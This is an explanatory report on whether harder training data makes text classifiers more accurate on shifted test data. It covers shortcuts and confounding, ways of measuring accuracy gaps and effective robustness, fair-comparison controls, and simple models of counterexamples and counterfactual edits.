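# Does harder training data make text classifiers more accurate on shifted test data?

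## What makes training data harder, and what makes a test shifted

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative, hateful or not hateful. Developers train it on texts that people have already labelled, then test it on labelled texts they kept out of training. Accuracy on those held-out texts (in-distribution accuracy) is often very high. Accuracy on texts for the same task from somewhere else (shifted accuracy) is usually lower, sometimes by a lot. A popular idea for narrowing the gap is to make the training data harder. But researchers mean at least five things by "harder" and at least three by "shifted", so two studies that seem to disagree may have tested different things.

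### Classifiers, fine-tuning and three tasks

Most of the classifiers in this literature begin as a pretrained language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, which has already learned general patterns of language by predicting missing words in a great deal of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on labelled examples of one task. Developers usually add a small set of new parameters that turn the model's internal representation of a text into a probability for each label, a recipe that Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, call the pretrain-finetune paradigm. The training algorithm then looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small:

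(1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is a training text, y_i is its recorded label, f_θ(x_i) is the classifier's output, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the classifier gives the recorded label a lower probability. The formula doesn't specify which words the label should depend on, so the classifier can learn to use any cue that lowers the average penalty.

Large language models can classify text from a written instruction alone, without fine-tuning. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the original predictor in 24 published papers with a prompted model. The prompted model matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's own labelled data. Part of the reason is that labels follow conventions that aren't clear from their names. In one hate speech dataset, annotators used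 "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote in-group supremacy and hate groups, a convention that a fine-tuned classifier can learn from examples. Learning it helps on held-out data from the same dataset, but may not help on a dataset whose annotators followed another rule.

Most of the evidence comes from three tasks. One is sentiment analysis, in particular deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral about one named target, which researchers often call an aspect. In "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", an example from *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* (Xing, Jin and colleagues, 2020), the correct label for the burgers is positive.

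Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote a new sentence to fit each label. In the instructions, the example caption was "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It is neutral towards a sentence about puppies chasing a stick, which might or might not be true.

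Hate speech detection sorts texts into hateful and non-hateful. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members because they belong to it. Under this definition, "I hate immigrants" is hateful and "I love immigrants" is not.

### Shortcuts and confounding

Suppose a classifier is asked for the sentiment towards the food in this invented restaurant review: "The food was delicious and the waiters were charming." It correctly answers "positive", but it could have relied on either "delicious" or "charming", and nobody can tell which from the score. If we change the review to "The food was stale but the waiters were charming", a classifier that relies on "charming" will wrongly answer "positive" again.

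"Charming" is a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. It works because of confounding: a second property of the text (the sentiment towards the service) varies together with the label (the sentiment towards the food), so a classifier can use one in place of the other. The two vary together because well-run restaurants tend to have both good cooks and good waiters. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) defines a spurious association as one due to confounding, such as a common cause, with no causal path between the two things. The paper's rough test is to imagine changing the property and ask whether the label would still apply. Here it would, because rude waiters would not make the food less delicious.

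This kind of confounding is very common in restaurant data. Xing and colleagues examined the restaurant reviews in SemEval 2014, the most widely used dataset for the task. They found that in 79.6% of test instances, the target has the same sentiment as everything else mentioned in the sentence. A classifier that ignored the target but always judged the sentence's overall sentiment correctly could be right about four times in five.

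Other tasks have their own shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes NLI classifiers that tend to answer "contradiction" when a word like "never" or "no" appears, and others that depend on how many words the two texts share. These shortcuts seem to come partly from how crowd workers wrote the examples. A quick way to write an entailed sentence is to delete a few words from the premise, which leaves a short hypothesis with the same vocabulary. In hate speech data, the names of minority groups appear disproportionately in abusive posts, so a classifier can label "I am a gay man" as toxic.

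A statistical definition of a shortcut is harder to give than one might expect. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, start from a label y and an attribute a of the text, and count the pair as a spurious correlation in the training data if

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

In words, the label is more or less common among texts with the attribute than among texts overall. Both "delicious" and "charming" satisfy this inequality, so the formula can identify cues that predict the label, but deciding which of them are illegitimate takes a judgement about meaning or causes. A cue can also predict the label without a model using it. In MNLI, a large NLI dataset with texts from many genres, "never" is associated with the contradiction label at an odds ratio of 2.86, but as Ravuru and Srivastava point out, this does not show that a classifier trained on MNLI relies on the word. Testing that requires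 removing the word while keeping the meaning, and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Five meanings of "harder"

The review with stale food and charming waiters is a multi-target example, a text that mentions several targets which may carry different labels. When the labels are opposed, the same words must be classified as negative for one target and positive for another, so a classifier that ignores the target cannot get both right. *Aspect Based Sentiment Analysis with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2018) introduced "small but difficult" datasets made of such sentences, each entered once for every target, and *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning Networks for Aspect-Category Sentiment Analysis* (2020) calls datasets of this kind hard. The largest is MAMS, which, according to the *Survey of Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis Datasets* (2022), requires at least two aspects with different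 sentiments in every sentence. Having several targets doesn't make a text hard if their labels agree. "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" is very easy because both targets are positive.

A dataset builder can also break a shortcut deliberately, by naming the cue in advance and arranging the data so that it no longer predicts the label. One way is to group the examples by label and by whether the cue is present, then keep equal numbers from each group, which makes the two sides of the inequality above equal. Another is to rewrite examples, as Xing and colleagues do when they turn the burger review into "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries". The correct label for the burgers stays the same, but the misleading cue now points to the opposite label. As Du and colleagues note, a builder can only break shortcuts that somebody has recognised.

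Adversarial examples are written by people trying to make a particular model answer wrongly, and the writers don't need to know which shortcut the model uses. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), a worker receives a passage and a target label, writes a hypothesis to fit, and immediately sees the model's probabilities. If the model answers correctly, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model answers wrongly, other people check that the writer's label is correct. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed it knew the goose's name, which follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral". The training set also keeps the attempts that the model answered correctly, so it contains many examples that didn't fool the model.

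Label-flipping edits change a text's correct label while altering as little of the text as possible. A collection of these edits is called counterfactually augmented data. Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one review, "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became one of the wildest, and the rating rose from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. For NLI, "Students are indoors" became "Students are on the soccer field", while the premise, about a lecture hall, stayed the same. Whatever the original and the edit share, such as the genre, the length, or the names of the actors, now appears once with each label, so a classifier cannot use it to tell the labels apart.

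In the remaining sense, a developer selects harder examples from an existing labelled pool instead of writing new ones. The developer runs a model over the pool and picks the examples it gets wrong, or those for which it gives no label a high probability. The developer may then train on these alone or, as Du and colleagues describe, place higher training weights on hard samples. Ravuru and Srivastava observe that several methods treat a model's errors as a stand-in for unknown groups of examples on which a shortcut fails. This assumes that the shortcut caused the errors, but models err for other reasons too.

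An example can be hard in one of these five senses without being hard in the others. "The food was stale but the waiters were charming" has two targets with opposed labels, yet a good current model may label both correctly and with high confidence. The edited film review is also easy on its own, since a reader who sees 8 stars out of 10 hardly needs the rest. It is useful because it is paired with the original. Broken shortcuts and label-flipping edits are properties of a set of examples, whereas fooling a model depends on one example and one model, and the same example can stop working when the model improves. Nie and colleagues moved from BERT to the stronger RoBERTa after their first round for roughly this reason.

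An example may also be hard because its label is debatable. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences must describe the same event, and neutral if they could describe different events. A model that splits its probability between the two labels is arguably right, yet selection by uncertainty would rank this pair near the top, even though it contains no shortcut to break.

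### Three kinds of shifted test

Formally, a test is shifted when its joint distribution of texts and labels differs from that of the training data, P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y). Nearly every test meets this definition. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* that almost any text can count as "out-of-distribution", because there is no settled way to define the distribution of a body of text. It is more useful to ask what changed between the training data and the test.

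Test data is often shifted because its topic or source differs from that of the training data. SNLI takes its premises from photo captions, while *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes MNLI as drawing on nine sources of written and spoken American English, so a classifier trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI has to label texts with unfamiliar subjects and styles. Hupkes and colleagues split the joint distribution of texts and labels into p(x), how common each text is, and p(y|x), which label a given text gets. If only p(x) changes, the shift is called covariate shift, but when the source changes, p(y|x) usually changes too. In their example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Annotation conventions can also differ between sources, in which case part of the lost accuracy comes from disagreement over what the labels mean.

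A second kind of test keeps the source of the texts but changes the correlation between the shortcut and the label. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, predict where Twitter users live from their tweets, with gender as the confounder. They arrange the data so that gender and location are strongly correlated in training and only weakly correlated in the test. In the restaurant example, this would mean training on ordinary reviews and testing on those where the food and service differ in quality. The texts may look the same as before, and each keeps its correct label, but good service comes with good food less often. This is the most direct way to expose a shortcut, provided the experimenter has guessed which one to look for.

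Other tests, called challenge tests, are built to be difficult. *HateCheck* contains 3,728 short cases in 29 groups. Each group targets a suspected weakness, and most cases come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]". The non-hateful cases are deliberately similar to hateful ones. People do not post such sentences in these proportions, so a poor score shows a particular failing but not how often it would matter on a real platform. The categories can overlap. For example, when Xing and colleagues flip the sentiment towards the fries, they create a challenge test by changing a link. A gain on a challenge test is only weak evidence of a gain on text from a new source, though people often mistake one for the other.

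### Learning the task, or learning the new difficulty

The argument for harder data is that if training rewards any cue that works, removing the cues that work for the wrong reason should make the classifier learn the task itself. Kaushik and colleagues hoped that changing only the factor of interest might produce classifiers that "hold up better when spurious associations do not transport out of domain". For example, a classifier that has learned to find the words about food in a review should also find them in reviews from a new city or reviews of a hotel.

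Alternatively, the classifier may learn only the new kind of difficulty. Suppose a developer trains it only on reviews with exactly two targets, food and service, one praised and the other criticised. The sentiment towards the service is then always the opposite of the sentiment towards the food. A classifier could find the words about the service, reverse their sentiment, and label the food sentiment correctly in every review without using a single word about the food. On ordinary reviews, where the two sentiments usually agree, the same rule would usually be wrong. Real datasets are less extreme, but any procedure for producing hard examples leaves some regularity behind, whether in the sentence patterns, the habits of the writers or the weaknesses of the one model they were trying to fool.

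In *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019), Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues raise a concern about a method from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), in which researchers fine-tune a model on a small portion of a challenge dataset and then test it on the rest. If the score rises, the model may have learned the phenomenon, for instance that "3 apples" entails "more than 2 apples", or it may have fitted the templates and the range of numbers in that dataset. Held-out examples from the same dataset cannot separate these explanations, because they contain the same regularities. Separating them requires a test that someone else collected in another way, or at least one in which the experimenter deliberately varied the sentence structure and the numbers.

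## How the accuracy gap is measured, and how it can mislead

The accuracy gap can be an especially misleading measure, even when someone else collected the shifted test data. It shrinks whenever a classifier becomes less accurate on test data from the same source as its training data and stays equally accurate on the shifted data.

### Three numbers from two tests

Write A_in for in-distribution accuracy and A_out for shifted accuracy. The usual ways of expressing the loss are

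absolute gap = A_in − A_out

relative drop = (A_in − A_out) / A_in

A classifier that scores 90% on its own test and 70% on an outside test (A_out) has an absolute gap of 20 percentage points and a relative drop of 22.2%. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the outside score and the gap as separate metrics, which is sensible because neither can be calculated from the other. The two tests can informally be called "in-house" and "out-of-house", but papers mostly use "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution", or "in-domain" and "cross-domain".

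Some studies report F1 or AUROC instead of accuracy. F1, for a given label, is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the texts that correctly received the label, FP those that wrongly received it, and FN those that should have received it but didn't. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The same gap formulas apply to both scores.

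The gap can also be negative, because some outside tests are easier than the in-distribution one. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports an NLI model that scores 45.9% on SNLI, its training dataset, but 96.2% on a group of outside cases about redundancy and 31.3% on a group about time. The same model therefore has gaps of about −50 and +15 points, depending on the outside test.

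### A smaller gap and a worse classifier

Suppose a developer trains two classifiers to judge the sentiment towards the food in restaurant reviews. One is trained on easy reviews, in which the food and the service are usually equally good, and the other on hard reviews, in which they differ. The developer tests each classifier on held-out reviews of the kind it was trained on, then tests both on the same set of hotel reviews. In this invented example, the classifier trained on easy reviews scores 90 on its own test and 70 on the hotel reviews, while the one trained on hard reviews scores 76 and 68.

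The gap has fallen from 20 points to 8, and the relative drop from 22.2% to 10.5%. A paper could truthfully announce that harder training data cut the gap by more than half. But out of every 1,000 hotel reviews, the new classifier gets 680 right and the old one got 700, so anyone with hotel reviews to classify should keep the old one. The arithmetic is

change in gap = change in A_in − change in A_out = (−14) − (−2) = −12

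The in-house score fell by 14 points, which is more than the gap shrank. In practice, the gap can shrink even when outside scores fall, as it did in a controlled trial of question answering (a different task, discussed with the trials of examples written to fool a model).

The remedy is to test every classifier on every test set. Two more invented numbers complete the table:

| Trained on | Easy test | Hard test | Shared outside test |
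|---|---|---|---|
| Easy reviews | 90 | 58 | 70 |
| Hard reviews | 84 | 76 | 68 |

Each column compares the classifiers on the same test, so a difference within a column can't come from one classifier having an easier test. The accuracy gap instead compares numbers along a row, where the test changes. Training on hard reviews raises accuracy by 18 points on the hard test, but lowers it by 6 on the easy test and by 2 on the outside test. The outside column deserves the most weight because its test data doesn't match either classifier's training data.

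*Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports results for detectors of machine-written text, each trained on the output of one of five language models and tested on the output of all five. A detector trained on text from TinyLlama had an AUROC of 0.976 on new TinyLlama text and 0.844 on text from Llama 3.1 8B. The same type of detector trained on Llama 2 13B text scored 0.992 on test text from that model but only 0.818 on the Llama 3.1 text. The detector that scored higher on text from its own training source therefore scored lower on text from a model that neither was trained on. In an early cross-dataset comparison for NLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2019) trained six models on different datasets and found that each had trouble when the test came from another corpus built for the same task.

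It helps to use several outside tests and report each result separately. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. One classifier had an AUC (another name for AUROC) of 0.996 when tested on examples from the same datasets as its training data, but 0.912 when tested on a dataset kept entirely out of training. The average gap of 8.4 points understates the problem on the datasets that matter, because some sources contain harmless prompts that the classifier labels almost perfectly either way, which pulls the average towards zero.

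### Fragile model or difficult test?

A low outside score may mean that a classifier failed to carry over what it had learned, or that the outside test is difficult for any classifier. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate these explanations by adding a measurement that most studies leave out: the score of a model trained on data from the outside source. They call the original source of training data the source domain and the outside one the target domain. SS is then the score of a model trained and tested on the source, ST the score of that model on the target, and TT the score of a model trained and tested on the target. They define

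source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

The source drop is the accuracy gap under another name. The target drop is the loss compared with a model that had the right training data. Subtracting one from the other gives

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The term in brackets, the in-domain difference, is positive when the target is harder than the source even for models trained on the target. It does not measure how well models transfer between domains. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary domains, A, B and C, on which models trained and tested on the same domain score 90, 80 and 70.

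| Shift | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | Their name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | Classic |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | Observed |
| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 | Unobserved |
| C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 | No challenge |

The shifts from A to B and from A to C have the same source drop, but the model trained on A beats the one trained on C when both are tested on C, so it's hard to call it fragile. Conversely, the model trained on C gains 15 points when tested on A, so the source drop shows no problem, yet the model still scores 5 points below one trained on A.

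Suppose a classifier trained on hotel reviews scores 74 on them (again, an invented number). For the classifier trained on easy data, the source drop of 20 then splits into a target drop of 4 and an in-domain difference of 16. For the one trained on hard data, the source drop of 8 splits into a target drop of 6 and an in-domain difference of 2. The hard-data classifier's target drop is 2 points larger because its accuracy on the hotel reviews is 2 points lower. When two classifiers share an outside test, their target drops always differ by exactly the difference in their shifted accuracy, because TT is the same for both and cancels. Shifted accuracy is therefore enough to decide which of two training sets is better for a given outside test. The target drop is useful for judging how much of the remaining loss better training data could recover.

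Calderon and colleagues measured both drops, mostly with F1 for classification, in more than 14,000 domain shifts across seven tasks. The average loss varied widely by task. For RoBERTa-large, it was 1.5 points in NLI (from 89.3 to 87.8) and 3.0 in sentiment analysis of whole reviews, but 23.9 in aspect-based sentiment analysis, where one of the domains was MAMS, the large collection of sentences with opposed sentiments. Across the NLI shifts of fine-tuned models, the in-domain difference accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop and 6% of the variation in the target drop. Some of that contrast is expected because the in-domain difference is one of the two parts of the source drop, but it still suggests that a large gap between NLI domains often means only that the new domain is harder. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the in-domain difference accounted for only 27% of the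 variation in the source drop, so the models do seem to transfer badly there.

Complete tables are also preferable because they use every dataset equally often as source and as target. The in-domain differences then cancel, and the average source drop equals the average target drop. In a study that trains on one dataset and tests on a few challenge sets, these differences may not cancel. Calderon and colleagues think many studies of this kind have made models look more fragile than they are.

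Measuring the target drop requires labelled training data from the outside source, which developers often lack. If that dataset is small or badly labelled, TT is lower, and every model trained on another source looks robust. *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) defines an "Acc-Gap" that is a target drop, so it can't be compared with gaps that other papers compute from the source score.

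### Effective robustness

Another way to interpret a shifted score is to ask whether it is higher than one would predict from the in-distribution score. The idea comes from image classification. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two famous image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. For CIFAR-10, with accuracies in percent, the new score was approximately

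new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

On this line, a model that scores 90% on the original test scores about 79% on the new one, and a model that scores 95% scores about 88%. The gap falls from roughly 11 points to 7 without any attempt to improve robustness. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11, so better models had smaller gaps there too.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used this trend as a baseline. They fit a curve β to ordinary models, so that β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with in-distribution accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is whatever it achieves beyond that:

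ρ(f) = A_out(f) − β(A_in(f))

A model on the curve has ρ = 0, however large its gap. Taori and colleagues compare a model that scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted one with a model that scores 90% and 76%. They call the first more robust because it loses 5 points and the other loses 14, but the second is more accurate on both tests and most users would rather have it. They therefore pair effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a developer applies an intervention to a model. As in the hotel-review example, a model can seem more robust while its shifted accuracy falls. Image models trained to resist tiny malicious changes in their input had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test made from video frames, while the average relative robustness for one common architecture was −8.5 points.

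The method is less reliable for text. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained each model on subsamples of different sizes, plotted shifted against in-distribution performance, and compared models at equal in-distribution performance. Larger models had higher average effective robustness in sentiment analysis but hardly any advantage in NLI. However, when the sentiment training data was SST-2, which consists of single sentences, larger models improved on SST-2 but not on IMDb, whose reviews are whole paragraphs, so their effective robustness fell. *GLUE-X* (2022) found a linear relation between in-distribution and shifted performance overall, but the relation was extremely weak for some individual tasks, which leaves no clear baseline for measuring effective robustness on them.

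Studies of harder training data have a further problem because their models have different in-distribution tests. In the invented table, if the easy test is the reference, the classifier trained on easy data falls from 90 to 70 and the one trained on hard data falls from 84 to 68, so hard data seems to help robustness. If the hard test is the reference, the classifier trained on easy data rises from 58 to 70 and the one trained on hard data falls from 76 to 68, so hard data seems to hurt robustness.

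Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, ran into this contradiction with image models trained on ImageNet and on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos. Each group looked more robust when the reference test matched the other group's training data. Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both reference tests at once:

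β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests, and a regression over many models supplies w_x, w_y and b. The function logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) stretches the scale near 0 and 1, and expit reverses this. Effective robustness is still the actual accuracy on the shifted test minus the predicted accuracy. Models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points with ImageNet as the only reference and zero with both references. For models trained on YFCC, the average fell from 2.6 points to 0.8.

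This is probably the right correction in principle for comparing easy and hard training data, but it requires many trained models. The LAION comparison used 107, many of them trained on mixtures of the two datasets in different proportions. All the experiments were on images, and the method assumes that the two reference tests resemble each other more than either resembles the outside test. Ordinary reviews and reviews written to fool a model may not meet that condition.

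### Giving more weight to unfamiliar texts

A shifted test set usually contains some texts that are much like the training data. A classifier can do well on these, fail on the rest, and still get a respectable average score. In *Depth F1*, Seegmiller, Gatto and Preum (2024) give an example where the training data is cell phone reviews and the test data is baby product reviews. A review praising some "protectors" could almost be about phone cases, unlike a review of a bowl that is hard for a toddler to throw but too big for some high chairs.

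Their metric gives more weight to reviews like the second. A language model first turns every text into a vector. The depth D(t) of a test text t is 2 minus its average cosine distance from the training texts, so a familiar text has high depth (1.23 for the protectors, 0.94 for the bowl). If s₀ is the training text with the greatest depth, each test text receives the weight

w_i = (D(s₀) − D(t_i)) / Σ_j (D(s₀) − D(t_j))

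and the weights add up to 1. Depth F1 is the ordinary F1 formula with these weights in place of counts. When every text has exactly one label and the score pools all labels, it reduces to the total weight of the correctly labelled texts. A cut-off λ can also remove the most familiar texts entirely, so that λ = 50 leaves the less familiar half.

Seegmiller and colleagues demonstrate Depth F1 with two simulated classifiers. One is equally likely to be right on any text, and the other gets worse as texts become less familiar. Their F1 scores are nearly equal, at 0.822 and 0.833. The first scores higher on Depth F1, at 0.829 against 0.809, and the second drops to 0.744 on the less familiar half. Real models didn't always do worse on less familiar texts. One that looked up similar training reviews before answering fell from an F1 of 0.282 to a Depth F1 of 0.171 on the least familiar tenth of a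 set of Yelp reviews. But a simple classifier trained on NLI examples from magazine articles and tested on telephone conversations rose from 0.415 to 0.549 on the least familiar tenth, which was only about 100 examples.

The weights depend on the training data, so an experimenter comparing two training sets should compute one set of weights and use it for both classifiers. If each classifier gets its own weights, the two are effectively being scored on different tests again. Depth also measures similarity of meaning, so it can easily miss a broken shortcut. For example, "The food was stale but the waiters were charming" is presumably close in meaning to thousands of ordinary restaurant reviews. A stricter score, which gives credit only when a classifier labels every variant of a text correctly, suits that problem better and should be used for the experiments on broken confounds.

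### What a fair comparison holds constant

Even on a shared test, a difference in shifted accuracy can have causes other than the difficulty of the training data, the simplest being the amount of it. Calderon and colleagues gave every domain within a task the same amount of labelled data, and found that more fine-tuning data generally raised scores both on the training domain and on other domains. If a developer adds 5,000 hard examples to a training set, the proper comparison is with the same set plus 5,000 ordinary examples.

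Training sets with the same number of examples may still differ in cost. Adversarial examples take repeated attempts and label checks, so the same money might buy two or three times as many ordinary ones. Comparing sets of equal size shows whether a hard example improves accuracy more than an ordinary one, but a developer deciding which data to buy needs a comparison at equal cost. Hard data could produce the more accurate classifier when the sets are the same size, but the less accurate one when they cost the same.

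The training sets should also contain the labels in the same proportions. If 70% of the hotel reviews are positive, a classifier that always answers "positive" is 70% accurate, and a training set with more positive examples can make a classifier give that answer more often. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which deals with tabular data, notes that shifts often come with class imbalance and that accuracy can be insensitive to it. The paper therefore also reports macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, on which the always-positive classifier would score poorly.

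Chance can affect measured accuracy in at least two ways. First, a random seed sets the starting values and the order of the examples in fine-tuning, and results on a shifted test can depend heavily on that seed. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) cites BERT models that differed only in their seeds and scored about the same on MNLI, but varied widely on HANS, a challenge test on which the rule "many shared words means entailment" fails half the time. Each training set therefore needs more than one run. Second, the test set is a sample. With 1,000 hotel reviews, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 70% extends nearly 3 points either way, so the hypothetical drop from 70% to 68% could easily be luck.

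Finally, the developer must not use the shifted test to choose the learning rate, the number of training passes or the final version of the model. Calderon and colleagues chose these settings with in-distribution data only, as did Liu and colleagues. When comparing two training sets, the developer should give each classifier the same number of tuning attempts, on held-out data from its own source. If the developer tries thirty versions of the classifier trained on hard data and reports the one that does best on the hotel reviews, those reviews have helped select the classifier and are no longer an independent test of it.

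## What theory predicts about hard examples

Theory can help identify the conditions that must hold for harder training data to improve accuracy on shifted test data, but no theorem predicts how many points it will add on a particular shifted test set. Many of these conditions appear in a classifier with only two cues.

### A classifier with two cues

Suppose a classifier judges the sentiment towards the food in a restaurant review from two things: whether the words about the food sound positive, and whether the words about the service do. The food words are the real feature. They match the label in 80% of training reviews, because some reviewers are sarcastic or use words that the classifier doesn't know. The service words are the shortcut, and they match the label in 90%. Positive and negative labels are equally common, and for a given label, whether one cue is right doesn't depend on whether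 the other is. (These numbers are invented too.)

With enough data, the weights that minimise the usual loss are

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of training reviews in which the cue matches the label. The service words get ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and the food words get ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Each cue adds its weight to the positive or the negative side, and the classifier picks the side with the larger total. If the cues conflict, the service words always win, so the food words never change an answer. Accuracy is 90% on held-out reviews from the same source, but 50% on a shifted test where good service says nothing about the food.

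Now the developer adds 286 counterexamples to the original 1,000 reviews. In each counterexample, the service words suggest the wrong label, as in "The food was stale but the waiters were charming". The food words suggest the right label in 80% of the counterexamples, as in the original reviews.

| Food words | Service words | Original reviews | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 720 |
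| Right | Wrong | 80 | 309 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 77 |

The service words now match the label in 900 of 1,286 reviews, or 70%, and their weight falls to 0.85. The food words keep their weight of 1.39, so they determine the prediction whenever the two disagree. Accuracy is 80% on both the original and shifted tests. The gap has closed, but accuracy on the original test has fallen by 10 points.

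Training on counterexamples to a shortcut improves accuracy on shifted test data only where the shortcut is less reliable than the real feature. The new classifier scores 80% wherever the food words are as reliable as before, while the old one scores whatever the service words would score alone. If the service words are right in 85% of some set of hotel reviews and the food words are still right in 80%, the new classifier scores 5 points lower than the old one.

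The developer needed only slightly more than 125 of the 286 counterexamples. The service words were right on 900 ordinary reviews and the food words on 800, so the food words, which are right 80% of the time, had to be right on just over 100 counterexamples to become the better rule. Adding more counterexamples doesn't change which rule is best until there are more than 3,500. The service words are then right so rarely that the best rule is to reverse them, and the classifier would get 90% of ordinary reviews wrong.

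The result also fails if the hard examples are of poor enough quality. Suppose the developer builds a harder training set from scratch. The service words again match the label in 70% of reviews, but the food words match in only 60% because many reviews are mislabelled or obscure. The food words now have a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which is less than the service words' 0.85, so the classifier relies on the shortcut again. It gives the same answer as the original one to every review. Its accuracy gap is 20 points instead of 40 only because it scores 70% instead of 90% on held-out data from its own training set.

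A few bad labels wouldn't do this much damage. The shortcut would survive only if the food words were wrong in about two thirds of 286 counterexamples, or in a third of 150.

### Editing only part of the meaning

The two-cue classifier has one real feature, but a sentence usually has several. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show why this matters for label-flipping edits. In one of their NLI examples, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis that the two children are eating something follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis flips the label to contradiction, but so would changing "two" to "three". If the training data contains only the first edit, "two" appears once with each label, as an irrelevant word would, so a simple classifier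 that counts words would give it no weight.

Their model makes this precise. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each text is a list of numbers with a real part x_r and a spurious part x_s, which vary around means that depend on the label:

x_r ~ N(y·μ_r, I), x_s ~ N(y·μ_s, I)

Here μ_r and μ_s are vectors of length 1, and I means that each coordinate has independent noise with variance 1. In shifted test data, the relation between x_r and y stays the same, but the one between x_s and y can change. A linear classifier fitted by least squares to unlimited training data has weights (μ_r/3, μ_s/3). It relies on both parts equally because nothing in the training data distinguishes them. The ideal robust classifier has weights (μ_r/2, 0).

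An edit moves a text by a vector z and reverses its label. The best edit moves the real part by −2y·μ_r, which takes it to the average position of the opposite class, and leaves the spurious part, x_s, unchanged. The spurious part is then uncorrelated with the label across the originals and edits combined, so its weight falls to zero. This gives the ideal classifier without anyone having to identify the shortcut.

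But suppose the editors change only some of the real features, and those features account for a share k of the squared length of μ_r. The unedited real features also become uncorrelated with the label, so they get zero weight. Under these assumptions, the accuracies are as follows, where x_s is pure noise in the shifted test.

| Training data | Original test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 92.1% | 76.0% |
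| Edits to all real features | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Edits to half (k = 0.5) | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Edits to a quarter (k = 0.25) | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Complete edits raise accuracy by 8 points on the shifted test and lower it by a similar amount on the original test. Edits to a quarter of the real signal lower accuracy on both tests, by 7 points on the shifted test and 23 on the original.

Joshi and He put the break-even point higher, at k = (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767, because their proof leaves out the correlation on the test data between edited and unedited real features. These features are correlated because both depend on the label. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a classifier's output and the ideal classifier's. With the correlation included, this error is (1 − k)/(2(1 + k)) after partial edits and 1/6 without edits. The two are equal at k = 0.5, the same point as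 for accuracy. Edits that cover too little of the meaning can still be worse than none, as Joshi and He conclude.

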